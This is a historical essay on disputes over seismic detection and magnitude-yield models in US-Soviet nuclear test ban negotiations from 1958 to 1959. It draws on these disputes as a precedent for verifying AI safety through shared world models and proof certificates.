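# Contested seismic models in nuclear test ban verification as a precedent for shared AI world models

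## Test bans, seismic waves and the models that decide compliance

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union argued about how to limit nuclear weapon tests. Underground tests are hidden from view, and for nearly thirty years neither government allowed the other's instruments on its territory. Each had to monitor the other by recording the seismic waves that explosions send through the Earth, often from thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists estimated what had exploded using formulas and assumptions about rock they had never seen. The two governments disputed those formulas and assumptions from 1958 to 1990, and the disputes helped determine which treaties they could sign.

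Some AI safety researchers have recently proposed that governments which distrust each other could exchange mathematical proofs that their AI systems are safe. Such a proof depends on a mathematical description of the world that both sides would have to accept. In the dispute over seismic models, hostile governments were trying to agree on a similar description.

### Why governments wanted test bans

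The push for a test ban began with fallout. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen device called Bravo in the Pacific. It released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT, more than twice what its designers had expected, and radioactive debris fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Twenty-three of the crew developed radiation sickness and one died, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on tests that year, but the tests continued. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric explosions by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958.

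Leaders had other motives for a ban. President Eisenhower complained to his advisers in 1954 that everybody took Americans for "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he thought a halt to testing would help. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s and hoped a ban would hold some of them back. Each superpower also stood to gain from slowing the other's weapons work. But the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of developing American warheads, wanted to go on testing to keep the American lead.

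Serious talks began in the summer of 1958, when scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed on a report about how to police a ban. The three nuclear powers opened formal negotiations on 31 October and then refrained from testing until the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961. On 5 August 1963 they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It leaves out underground tests because the negotiators could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted to visit the sites of suspicious events, and lowered its demand from 20 visits a year to 8 or 10. The Soviet Union regarded the inspectors as spies and never offered more than three.

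Testing moved underground, and *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) puts the worldwide rate over the next three decades at about one explosion a week. On 3 July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. A companion treaty in 1976 set the same limit for individual peaceful explosions. The US Senate held up both treaties until 1990, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough.

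The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, followed in 1996. Negotiators in Geneva failed to reach consensus on the text that August, so the UN General Assembly took the unusual route of adopting it on 10 September (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. The CTBTO (2026), the organisation that prepares the treaty's monitoring system, nonetheless credits it with helping to create a strong norm against testing. After a conference in September 2025, the CTBTO counted 187 signatures and 178 ratifications.

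### Waves, magnitude and yield

Satellites can detect the light from explosions in the air, and underwater sensors can detect explosions in the sea. A deep underground explosion gives a distant observer little besides seismic waves. The most useful of these is the P wave, which alternately squeezes and stretches the rock in its direction of travel, much as sound does to air. It is the fastest seismic wave, so it reaches a distant station before the larger surface waves that would otherwise hide it.

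A monitoring network has up to three tasks. Detection means establishing that a seismic event happened and roughly where. Analysts pick a signal out of the constant trembling from wind, surf and traffic, then use its arrival times, usually at four or more stations, to work out the event's latitude, longitude, depth and starting time. Identification means establishing whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion. If a treaty permits explosions up to a certain size, the network must also estimate the yield, the energy the explosion released.

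The yield of a nuclear explosion is measured in kilotons (kt). A kiloton was originally the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT, but measurements of that energy vary, so American scientists in the wartime bomb project fixed it at a trillion calories. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kt. The Soviet Union used the same definition, but the two countries may still have calculated yields slightly differently. Yield includes only the "prompt" energy of an explosion, and the Office of Technology Assessment knew of no generally accepted rule for which energy counts as prompt.

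A distant station cannot measure yield. It measures the movement of the ground, from which seismologists calculate a seismic magnitude:

magnitude = log₁₀(amplitude ÷ period) + distance correction

The amplitude is the size of the ground movement in nanometres (billionths of a metre), and the period is the duration of one wave cycle in seconds. The correction compensates for the wave weakening on its way to the station and also depends on the depth of the event. Because the scale is logarithmic, one unit of magnitude corresponds to a tenfold difference in amplitude.

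Getting from magnitude to yield takes another formula, the magnitude-yield relation:

m = A + B log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. Seismologists find the constants A and B by fitting the line to explosions whose yields they know. The US government classified the constants it used.

### One invented explosion, from recording to verdict

A compliance model is all the data, formulas and assumptions used to judge from a measurement whether an agreement was kept. Suppose two hostile states, the monitor and the tester, have agreed not to test above 5 kt. The monitor records a P wave from the tester's territory. This event is invented, but the magnitude-yield relations below are real.

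The monitor has six stations in range. Four show a clear signal, and noise hides any signal at the other two. At one of the four, the ground moves by 10 nanometres with a period of one second. The logarithm of 10 is 1 and the distance correction for that station is 3.8, so the magnitude there is 4.8. The other three stations give 4.55, 4.70 and 4.95, so the average is 4.75.

The tester can already object to the average. The two stations are blank because the waves there were weak, so leaving them out raises the average. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of an event whose true average over six stations is 4.0 but whose measured average is 4.5, because only the three strongest readings rise above the noise. The tester can also dispute the distance correction, which is an average over many earthquakes and will not fit any single path exactly.

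The monitor must next identify the event. Depth and location alone rule out over 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as possible nuclear tests, but this event is shallow and in a plausible place, and its waves look like those of an explosion. The tester says it was a quarry blast, which is hard to refute from the recording because a chemical explosion in a mine sends out much the same waves as a nuclear one. The monitor has a good counterargument, that mining companies hardly ever set off thousands of tons of explosives at once, but it relies on knowledge of mining, and the tester knows more about its own mines than the monitor does.

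Then the monitor has to convert 4.75 into kilotons. Richards and Zavales give three relations, from different dates and places, and they lead to very different answers:

| Relation | Origin | Yield at magnitude 4.75 | Under a 5 kt limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | Apparently the basis of US testimony to Congress in 1959 | about 19 kt | almost four times the limit |
| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | The US test site in Nevada, published 1981 | about 10 kt | twice the limit |
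| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Part of the main Soviet test site, published 1992 | about 2.5 kt | half the limit |

For the Soviet site, log Y = (4.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 0.4, so Y is about 2.5. Every row uses the same recordings. Because the relation is logarithmic, a disagreement of 0.3 magnitude units at that slope changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 2.5.

This link gives a rival the most to argue about. The monitor will naturally take its constants from its own test site, where it knows the yields. The tester will reply that its own rock carries seismic waves better, so its explosions look bigger than they are. That may well be true, but the tester holds the evidence, and a state that was cheating would make the same claim.

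Even if the two sides agree on a best estimate of 6 kt, whether that breaches a 5 kt limit depends on the margin of error built into the model. The Office of Technology Assessment compares this to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Police do not write a ticket when the radar shows 58.7, because speedometers and radar are both slightly inaccurate, but they do at over 65. By that standard, a reading of 160 kt under the 150 kt treaty would prove very little, and a violation would become likely only at about 180 to 190 kt. The size of the margin is a choice, and a monitor worried about violations will want a narrower one than a tester working close to the limit.

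Verifying a total ban takes fewer steps, because any nuclear explosion violates the ban and nobody has to estimate the yield. The disputes over detecting and identifying explosions remain.

### The limit, the instruments and the law

A compliance model is separate from the treaty limit, which is what the parties promise. Article I of the 1996 treaty, as reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but gives no method for finding out whether one took place. Two governments can therefore accept the same wording and disagree about every step in checking compliance with it.

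A good seismometer registers ground movements about as small as the spacing between atoms, and two rivals can work from identical recordings. In the invented case, they could do so and still estimate yields of 19 kt and 2.5 kt. More sensitive stations would fill in the two blank readings in the average, but they would not supply the constants for the tester's rock.

Finally, governments make the legal judgement. Because a device can explode with more force than its designers intended, Washington and Moscow agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" of the 150 kt limit in a year would not be a violation, although either side could ask for consultations. A compliance model could therefore correctly show that a test exceeded the limit even though no violation had occurred.

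How sure a government needs to be before it signs a treaty or accuses another state of cheating is also a political question, because it depends on how much the government values the treaty and how much it thinks a cheat would gain. Richards and Zavales see scientists overstepping into such political judgments from the start. Early in 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised the White House on whether a ban could be monitored. The panel had seismic data from only one underground nuclear explosion and no diplomats among its members, but it concluded that the political advantages of a ban were large.

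### Proofs that depend on a model

The AI proposal depends on a model in a similar way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a proof certificate that others can check. The certificate proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a flawless proof covering n steps will meet its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a thousand and a thousand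 steps, that guaranteed minimum is only about 37 percent. Similarly, anyone could prove that magnitude 4.75 and the 1959 relation together give 19 kt, even if the tester had fired only 2.5 kt.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that certificates could help parties cooperate when they do not trust each other. They cite nuclear treaties as an encouraging precedent, specifically the checks on whether nuclear activities have been turned to military use. The test ban talks are a closer match, because the rivals there had to agree on a model of how the world works before a measurement could count as evidence. They only sometimes succeeded. What lets rivals agree on such a model, and what breaks the agreement?

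## Detection and identification at the 1958 Conference of Experts

The rivals first agreed on a model at the Conference of Experts, held in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Over thirty sessions, scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met scientists from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. They produced a joint report recommending a single worldwide network to detect secret nuclear tests, which was more than most people in Washington had expected.

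### A letter with two readings

The conference grew out of a dispute between the United States, which refused to give up testing until a control system was in place, and the Soviet Union, which wanted the ban first and maintained that inspections without a treaty would only help American spies. On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing an intensive series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and invited the others to do the same. The timing embarrassed the United States, which was about to begin its own series. Eisenhower called the announcement a "gimmick", and on 8 April he proposed that technical experts from both sides meet to study controls. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, turned him down, saying that a ban was a matter for governments and a study would only delay it.

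Eisenhower asked again for technical studies on 28 April, this time describing them as "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Americans took this to mean that the experts would find out whether a ban was feasible at all, as Richards and Zavales explain. The Soviets took it to mean that the meeting was a formality before a treaty that was now bound to follow. The wording favours the Soviet reading, since governments can only put a decision into effect once they have made it. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, by the historian Barth, quotes a further line in which Eisenhower looked forward to an agreement that "could begin to operate very shortly after it was signed".

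The ambiguity seems to have been an accident. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed Eisenhower and most of the American scientists involved, report in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966) that the State Department drafted and sent the letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, the two agencies most opposed to a ban. Earlier that month the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had thought it extremely unlikely that Khrushchev would agree to technical talks. Khrushchev agreed on 9 May, but the two governments never settled whether an agreement among the experts would oblige them to stop testing, as Moscow insisted and Washington denied.

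### Who went to Geneva

The American government chose its three delegates to balance one another. James Fisk, a vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, chaired the Western side and was considered neutral on a test ban. Robert Bacher, a physicist, was moderately in favour. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the University of California Radiation Laboratory, was opposed. He fell ill during the conference and died soon afterwards. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted to appoint Edward Teller, a leading promoter of the hydrogen bomb, but gave up when he met too much resistance.

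This balancing suggests that officials did not think the answers depended on science alone. Dulles nonetheless told the press that the experts would treat their task as "a purely scientific technical matter" and that he foresaw no need for political guidance. The State Department sent three advisers, none of them senior.

The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov. A senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, was also a full member. He never spoke in the formal sessions, but participants could see that he had a large say in the Eastern position.

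Fisk's team had about five weeks to prepare, and it left without a detection threshold, the smallest yield that the network must catch. No network can catch every explosion, so somebody has to choose one. The choice depends on how much a rival could gain from testing below the threshold, which is a military and political judgement. Several scientists urged the administration to set a figure, but it never did. Experts who were asked in public how many stations the Soviet Union would need gave very different answers. One professor at the California Institute of Technology thought ten would be enough, while another, the seismologist Frank Press, thought that even a hundred might miss some explosions of 2 kt or more. Jacobson and Stein attributed most of this spread to the missing threshold.

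The delegates' one firm political instruction was that any network must reach into mainland China. Because the United States did not recognise the Chinese government, the delegates were not allowed to mention China and had to ask for a "worldwide" system instead.

### How the experts reached agreement

Herbert Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* is a participant's account. Scoville advised the Western delegation and had sat on the Bethe panel, which advised the White House earlier in 1958. He wrote for officials, and the CIA released the article only in 1993, so he had little reason to make the events look better for the public, though he had some reason to view the result favorably.

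The conference began with a political dispute in which the Soviet delegates tried to make the West promise to end testing if the conference succeeded. The Western side refused. The Soviets asked for a day's delay, apparently to consult Moscow, and then gave way. After that, the experts considered the methods of detection one by one.

The Soviet scientists proposed ranges for detecting explosions by sound waves in the air, which they had calculated from theory. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 recordings of real nuclear explosions and showed that the practical ranges were much shorter. After some argument, the Soviets accepted the Western text with small changes. Scoville took this as the first sign that they would accept facts that went against their position. On another occasion, though, Semenov amused the Western scientists by telling them that the experimental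 evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories.

Radioactive debris caused more disagreement, because the best way to collect it is by aircraft and the Soviet government feared aerial spying. Its delegates insisted for several weeks that ground stations were enough. Eventually they agreed that planes could collect samples over a country's territory if the planes belonged to that country, flew on routes set in advance and carried foreign observers. This was the only passage whose wording the Western scientists sent to Washington for approval.

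Neither side would say how well its own detection system worked, so the Soviets argued mostly from theory and the Americans used data that was already public. Fedorov departed from this once, when he declared that the Soviet Union had detected 32 explosions in the current American Pacific series and gave the time of each. The Atomic Energy Commission had announced only fourteen. The Americans had planned 32, but only 30 had gone off. The Western scientists concluded that he had got the list by some means other than the detection methods under discussion, and Jacobson and Stein suggest that Soviet ships may have been listening to American radio traffic.

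### One underground explosion

The experts had almost no data on underground tests. On 19 September 1957 the United States had fired Rainier, a 1.7 kt device, in Nevada to find out whether some weapons could be tested without fallout. It was the first nuclear explosion to keep all its radioactive debris underground. The scientists had prepared the shot in a hurry with few instruments. Because the government had announced the test beforehand, some ordinary earthquake stations tried to record it at their own expense.

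The Atomic Energy Commission at first said that Rainier's signals had reached only 250 miles (400 km). After scientists protested, it corrected the figure to 3,700 km, because a station at Fairbanks, Alaska, had recorded the wave. But that recording shows many other wiggles of about the same size on the same day, and without advance notice analysts might not have noticed Rainier's. Richards and Zavales estimate that about ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves as large as Rainier's. An analyst therefore has to work out which signals at which stations belong to the same event before trying to identify it.

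A single explosion is a poor basis for a magnitude-yield relation because one data point cannot determine the slope. The Soviets proposed taking the slope from theory and TNT explosions, while the Americans preferred to stay close to the data from the Rainier explosion. The two sides also measured seismic waves on different scales. The text they agreed on was much more optimistic than the original American presentation, although it did not contradict the Rainier data.

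### The first-motion test

To tell explosions from earthquakes, the Western scientists relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes the rock outward on all sides, so the P wave first moves the ground up at every distant station. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, pushing the surrounding rock in some directions and pulling it in others. The pushes and pulls fall into opposing quadrants around the source, as the CIA's *Winnowing Wheat from Chaff* describes. At stations in the pulled quadrants, the ground first moves down.

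A clear downward first movement at even one station marks an event as an earthquake. Upward first movement at every station is much weaker evidence of an explosion, because an earthquake also pushes the ground upward in some quadrants, and all the stations may lie in those. If each station had an even chance of recording upward movement, five stations would all record it in about one earthquake out of 32. The experts therefore wanted at least five stations, well spread around the event, each with a signal strong enough to show the first movement clearly. They expected this to identify 90 percent of earthquakes as earthquakes. The rest would remain possible tests, and seismic records alone could not prove that any of them was one.

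The Soviet side wanted to rely on existing earthquake stations, many of them run by Soviet staff. The Western scientists doubted the equipment and pointed out that anyone can make a seismometer record a push as a pull by swapping a few wires. This kind of fraud is very effective against the first-motion test. One false downward reading can get an explosion classified as an earthquake, so a cheating government would not need to tamper with its whole network.

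The Western side also refused to accept any criterion except first motion, on the grounds that no other had been shown to work. This ruled out features of a recording that can be read from fewer or weaker signals, some of which the Soviets wanted to use. Seismologists later found other good criteria. According to the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), they now distinguish small explosions from earthquakes by comparing the ground's movement at many frequencies.

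### Three networks

Fedorov opened the discussion of a complete system by proposing 100 to 110 control posts, stations equipped with all the agreed instruments. He had apparently spaced them according to the range of sound waves in the air, a method suited to atmospheric explosions. The Western scientists replied that underground tests were the hardest to monitor and should determine the spacing. Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, then calculated that identifying 90 percent of 1 kt underground explosions, with first motion visible at five posts, would take about 650 posts worldwide. The Americans insisted that this was a calculation and not a proposal, but Fedorov made clear that he would not accept it.

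On 5 August Sir William Penney, the senior British delegate, presented a compromise on behalf of the Western side. It kept the American method and raised the threshold for identification to 5 kt.

| Network | Control posts | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 | By a Western estimate, identifies 5 percent of explosions at 1 kt, 50 percent at 5 kt and 90 percent at 20 kt |
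| American calculation | About 650 | Identifies 90 percent at 1 kt |
| Penney's compromise | 160 to 170 on land, plus about ten ships | Clears 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a 5 kt explosion, but few at 1 kt |

Penney's posts would be about 1,000 km apart in earthquake zones and up to 1,700 km apart in quieter parts of the continents. They would probably detect an underground explosion of 1 kt, but their readings would usually not be enough to distinguish it from an earthquake, so a test of 2 or 3 kt might well be detected but not identified.

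Scoville recalls that the Soviets, by their own method, would have needed only 130 posts for the same 5 kt threshold, and that they accepted the Western figure shortly before the conference ended. That figure meant 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory, each with a staff of 30 or more.

Fisk suggested a report describing the capabilities and limits of all three networks, which would have let governments choose how much risk to run. Fedorov would agree only to a report that recommended one network. Fisk tried hard to find out from Washington whether Penney's network carried an acceptable risk for the United States, but he got no answer, and the two sides settled on a version of it on 11 August. Jacobson and Stein think many of the Western scientists realized only around then that they had been setting the terms of a treaty negotiation. For the next three years the diplomats took 170 to 180 posts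 as their starting point.

### What the report promised

The experts concluded that it was "technically feasible" to set up a "workable and effective control system", with the "capabilities and limitations" they had described. Most of the public took this to mean that a ban could be policed. But the limitations were considerable. The experts' report estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look just like underground explosions of about 5 kt (*What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1958). According to Richards and Zavales, 20 was the Soviet estimate and 100 the American one, so the range recorded a disagreement among the experts.

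If those events were the 10 percent that the first-motion test could not identify as earthquakes, then between 200 and 1,000 earthquakes a year were as strong as a 5 kt explosion. That count depends on the magnitude a 5 kt explosion produces, which the experts could estimate only from the Rainier test. Further American tests that autumn undermined the count.

Inspectors would have to investigate these unexplained events on site. The instruments could narrow each search to 40 to 80 square miles (about 100 to 200 square kilometres), roughly one to two times the area of San Francisco. The inspectors would look for recent tunnels and signs of heavy supply traffic, and might have to drill hundreds of feet for radioactive rock. After the Rainier test, investigators took more than two months to find any, even though they knew exactly where the explosion had been.

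### What the report left open

The experts barely discussed deliberate evasion. Bethe presented a paper arguing that a tester could not muffle an underground explosion, a claim that turned out to be wrong. Brown listed several tricks that would make identification difficult, and two other Americans described ways of shielding an explosion. The Soviets treated these ideas as unimportant, and the conference's report mentioned them only in passing.

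The experts could have read published suggestions for hiding a test. In June a US Senate subcommittee had published replies from more than thirty earth scientists to questions that included how they would hide one. Several suggested wiring the bomb to a seismometer so that it would go off during a large earthquake. Others recommended working mines, where blasting and digging attract no notice. An engineer from Dallas advised bringing in the equipment by helicopter to avoid leaving tracks. A network designed around earthquakes and undisguised explosions had not been tested against any of these methods.

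The experts also failed to settle who would decide on inspections. The Western side wanted fixed criteria, under which any unexplained signal above a given size would automatically lead to an inspection. The Soviets wanted the control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The report says that the commission "can send an inspection group". Both sides could sign this wording because it doesn't specify who may block an inspection.

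Fedorov suggested that one or two foreign controllers at each post would be enough to prevent cheating. The Western delegates declined to discuss this because they considered staffing a political matter, although they had rejected Soviet-run stations partly because wires could easily be swapped. The report says each post would need about 30 people and leaves their nationalities to the diplomats.

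### Propaganda victory or scientific agreement

Critics in the United States soon called the conference a Soviet propaganda victory. Teller complained that nobody had stressed the network's limits or considered deliberate cheating, and compared secret testers to bootleggers, who have "a great advantage" over the police. Events gave the critics some support. On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty based on the report and to stop testing for a year once talks began. The offer was close to what the Soviets had asked for in the opening days at Geneva, and Eisenhower made it over objections from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. A week later Khrushchev accepted the report's recommendations but announced that modern science could detect any nuclear explosion, which contradicts the report.

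Scoville, by contrast, thought the Soviets had made three large concessions by accepting sampling flights, control posts on Soviet soil and the principle of inspection. Many American delegates had arrived suspecting that the Soviets wanted a weak system so that they could test in secret, but Scoville says every Western representative he discussed this with had changed his mind by the end. He also argues that a government planning to cheat would have welcomed a less sensitive network, whereas the Soviets kept pressing for one that worked down to 1 kt.

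That last argument is weak, because by the Western estimate the 100 or so posts that the Soviets offered would have identified only one in twenty explosions of that size. The Soviets could therefore ask for high sensitivity without accepting a network that could achieve it. Their concessions are better evidence, especially since they concerned the things the Soviet government was most secretive about. But the government would not have to act on them until a treaty came into force. Scoville's own confidence in the network also depended on inspections. He wrote that without inspections the network could not prevent even moderately large underground tests.

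The experts reached real scientific agreement where they had data, as the argument over sound waves shows. On underground tests they had too little data to settle their differences, so they compromised. The Soviets gained an advantage mostly because Washington had sent its scientists without a threshold and ended up with a network that nobody in the government had approved. Not everyone in Washington thought the Soviets had won. By the end of the year, Dulles was giving credence to the theory that Geneva had shown the Soviets how far behind they were in nuclear weapons, and that they now wanted a way out.

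The Soviet scientists' optimism about detection eventually proved justified. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismology had reached the performance the United States was asking for in 1963, even though nobody built the Geneva network.

### No rule for changing the model

The experts wrote that each of the main methods would probably become more capable. They made no provision for new measurements showing that the network was worse than they had promised, and they did not say who could reopen their figures or on what evidence.

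The Geneva report was harder to correct than an ordinary scientific paper because it was also the basis of a negotiation, and both governments had formally sent it to the United Nations. When American scientists brought new data in 1959, Fedorov treated the report as a binding legal document and the data as mere "views".

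## How the same explosions gave two models in 1959

The American data that Fedorov dismissed as "views" came from Hardtack II, a series of 37 weapon and safety tests that the United States rushed through in Nevada before the diplomatic talks opened on 31 October 1958. Seven or eight were underground, depending on the account. Only two of these, Logan and Blanca, produced seismic waves strong enough to reveal much about detection. Logan was a 5 kt shot on 16 October. Blanca followed on 30 October, and Jacobson and Stein put its yield at 19 kt, while Barth put it at 22 kt. Within about a year, American and Soviet seismologists had fitted different magnitude-yield relations to these tests, and each side used its own to argue about how hard a ban would be to police.

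### What the new tests did to the old estimate

Hardtack II first showed the Americans that they had overestimated the magnitude of Rainier, the single underground explosion behind the 1958 report. They had estimated it at 4.25 from seven well-equipped stations fairly near the test site. The same seven stations gave 4.6 for Logan and 5.0 for Blanca, while a wider set of seventeen gave 4.4 and 4.8. The seven were evidently in places where waves from Nevada arrive strongly. The analysts had also left three stations at similar distances out of the Rainier average because they had not detected the explosion at all. They now lowered Rainier to 4.06, although the margin of error on both estimates was 0.4, about twice the correction.

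First motion, the test the experts had relied on to tell earthquakes from explosions, also turned out harder to read. American seismologists now thought the first movement had to be three times as large as the background noise, rather than twice as large, as the experts had assumed.

Officials from the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission met on 30 December to decide what to do. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, they had the seismologists' conclusion that the experts' statements about 5 kt "apply more nearly to about 20 KT". Two of the new findings are enough to produce that figure. Signals were about 60 percent as strong as expected, and first motion had to be 1.5 times as strong as expected to be readable, so an explosion had to produce 2.5 times the amplitude of a 5 kt one.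 If amplitude grows with the two-thirds power of yield, that takes about four times the yield, or 20 kt.

Fisk warned the meeting that further tests might move the estimate in either direction. James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, thought the Soviets would be suspicious at first but would probably accept the data as accurate. He gave the results to Tsarapkin on 5 January 1959. The President's Science Advisory Committee had approved them, though some of its members later felt it had acted too quickly.

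Carl Romney, a seismologist who worked for the US Air Force, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. The experts had estimated only 20 to 100 for all the continents.

### A binding text or a working estimate

Wadsworth was wrong about the Soviet reaction. Tsarapkin called the American paper "preliminary and hastily prepared" and refused for most of the year to let scientists discuss it. His one good argument was that new information can always turn up, so negotiators who reopen their technical basis each time will never finish. He proposed leaving the problem to the control organisation that the treaty would create. In March 1959 the Soviet Union accepted an American draft article requiring a review of the control system two years after the treaty came into force. It was therefore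 willing to revise the model, but only after the United States had bound itself to stop testing.

The Americans regarded the 1958 report as an estimate based on one underground explosion, Rainier, and expected to revise it now that they had data from several. That is ordinary scientific practice, and Fisk maintained that nobody had presented the Rainier data as final. But the Americans also owned nearly all the new data, and the Atomic Energy Commission was already citing the new results as a reason to leave underground tests out of the treaty, so the Soviets had some grounds for suspicion.

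According to Jacobson and Stein, the Americans also believed that in practice nothing new could be added to an agreed text after it was signed, so they made their estimates as cautious as they could. Bethe told the Soviets that American scientists knew more about instruments than they had in 1958, and then that the future control commission would know no more than they already did. Jacobson and Stein point out that the two claims are hard to reconcile.

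### The seismograph

In November 1959 the Soviet Union gave way to diplomatic pressure and sent its scientists to Geneva for Technical Working Group 2, which met until December. Fedorov and Fisk again led the two sides. Fisk had instructions to update the estimates of what the network could detect, but Fedorov's agenda excluded renegotiating them. They agreed on an agenda vague enough to cover both positions and argued about the issue throughout the meetings.

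The Soviet delegation first objected to the instrument. The Americans had recorded Hardtack II with the Benioff seismograph, which did not match the one the experts had specified in 1958, so the Soviets concluded that its readings were irrelevant to the network. Their instrument specialist, Ivan Pasechnik, added that it distorted the waves. Fisk answered that no existing seismograph, Soviet or otherwise, met the 1958 specification. When the Americans argued that the Benioff fell within the specification, Fedorov replied that the Bible was open to many interpretations but the experts' report was not.

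He was mistaken, because the Russian and English texts described different instruments. Their specifications for magnification and response did not match, and each delegation had read them as describing its own country's seismographs. The only American scientist at the 1958 conference who was fluent in Russian had left before the experts settled the final wording.

The Americans then built a seismograph to match the Soviet reading of the text and installed it in Oklahoma on 9 December, beside an instrument like those used for Hardtack II. When a small earthquake occurred within eight hours, the instrument built to the Soviet reading showed the first motion much less clearly. This was good evidence against the Soviet objection as it applied to first motion, but it could not show what magnitudes other instruments would have given for Logan and Blanca. Fedorov's team kept insisting that data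 from the wrong instrument did not count.

### The scale and the stations

The two sides also disagreed about how to calculate magnitude from a recording. Charles Richter had defined magnitude for local earthquakes. Seismologists extended the idea to distant ones, and by 1959 they had three scales that did not quite agree and no settled way to convert between them. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko remarked that "an unobjective seismologist" who wanted low readings would choose the local scale, as he believed the Americans had done. Romney called this presentation "an incredibly complicated distortion of the magnitude scales". Both men cited Richter and his colleague Beno Gutenberg as their authorities.

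Riznichenko then dropped every station between 1,100 and 2,500 km from the explosion, a range that seismologists call the shadow zone. A layer hundreds of kilometres down, in the upper mantle, slows seismic waves and spreads them out, so that they arrive weakly or not at all at stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 km away. Unless the distance correction allows for this, a station there will give too low a magnitude. Riznichenko also dropped Woody and Barrett, two stations in southern California whose readings were far below the others. For Blanca, the Soviet average magnitude was 5.1 and the American average was 4.8.

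Romney and the statistician John Tukey answered for the American side. Romney said his side used all the data and used it properly. Tukey said a statistician who followed the Soviet procedure "would be looked at in a very peculiar way" by almost any colleague.

Tukey's objection is strongest for the Woody and Barrett stations. Riznichenko suspected them because their readings were low, and discarding readings for being low biases the average upward. The Americans had just made a similar mistake with Rainier by averaging only the stations where the signal was strong.

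The shadow zone is a harder case. Riznichenko excluded those stations for their distance, citing a physical effect that Richards and Zavales describe as real and important. Romney's own paper from that year, *Amplitudes of Seismic Body Waves from Underground Nuclear Explosions*, found that the ordinary P wave weakened with the cube of distance out to 1,100 km, then disappeared and was replaced by a later wave with a relatively large amplitude. That counts against a claim that stations in this range simply read low. The right remedy was a better distance correction, and Riznichenko presented his exclusion as a stopgap until someone worked one out. He would also have had to treat earthquakes the same way, because otherwise explosions would seem larger than earthquakes that shook the ground equally hard.

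The recordings varied widely, so neither procedure could give a very certain result. Fewer than thirty of the American stations that recorded Logan and Blanca had seismographs calibrated well enough to measure magnitude.

### Two curves, and a third

The two delegations fitted different lines to the data they kept. The Americans got M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviets, who also left out the smaller explosions and recalculated some magnitudes, got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The table compares these with two other relations for Nevada.

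| Relation | Use | Magnitude at 1 kt | Magnitude at 5 kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 3.65 + log Y | American, late 1959 | 3.65 | 4.35 |
| M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y | Soviet, late 1959 | 4.20 | 4.67 |
| m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y | American, apparently from the start of 1959 | 3.90 | 4.37 |
| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Published for Nevada in 1981 | 3.92 | 4.49 |

At 1 kt, the American and Soviet lines are 0.55 magnitude units apart, a factor of about 3.5 in wave amplitude. At 5 kt they are 0.32 units apart, a factor of about two. They meet at about 45 kt, well above the yield of any explosion used to draw them. The 1981 relation runs almost exactly halfway between them at both 1 kt and 5 kt, although seismologists had changed how they measured magnitude by then.

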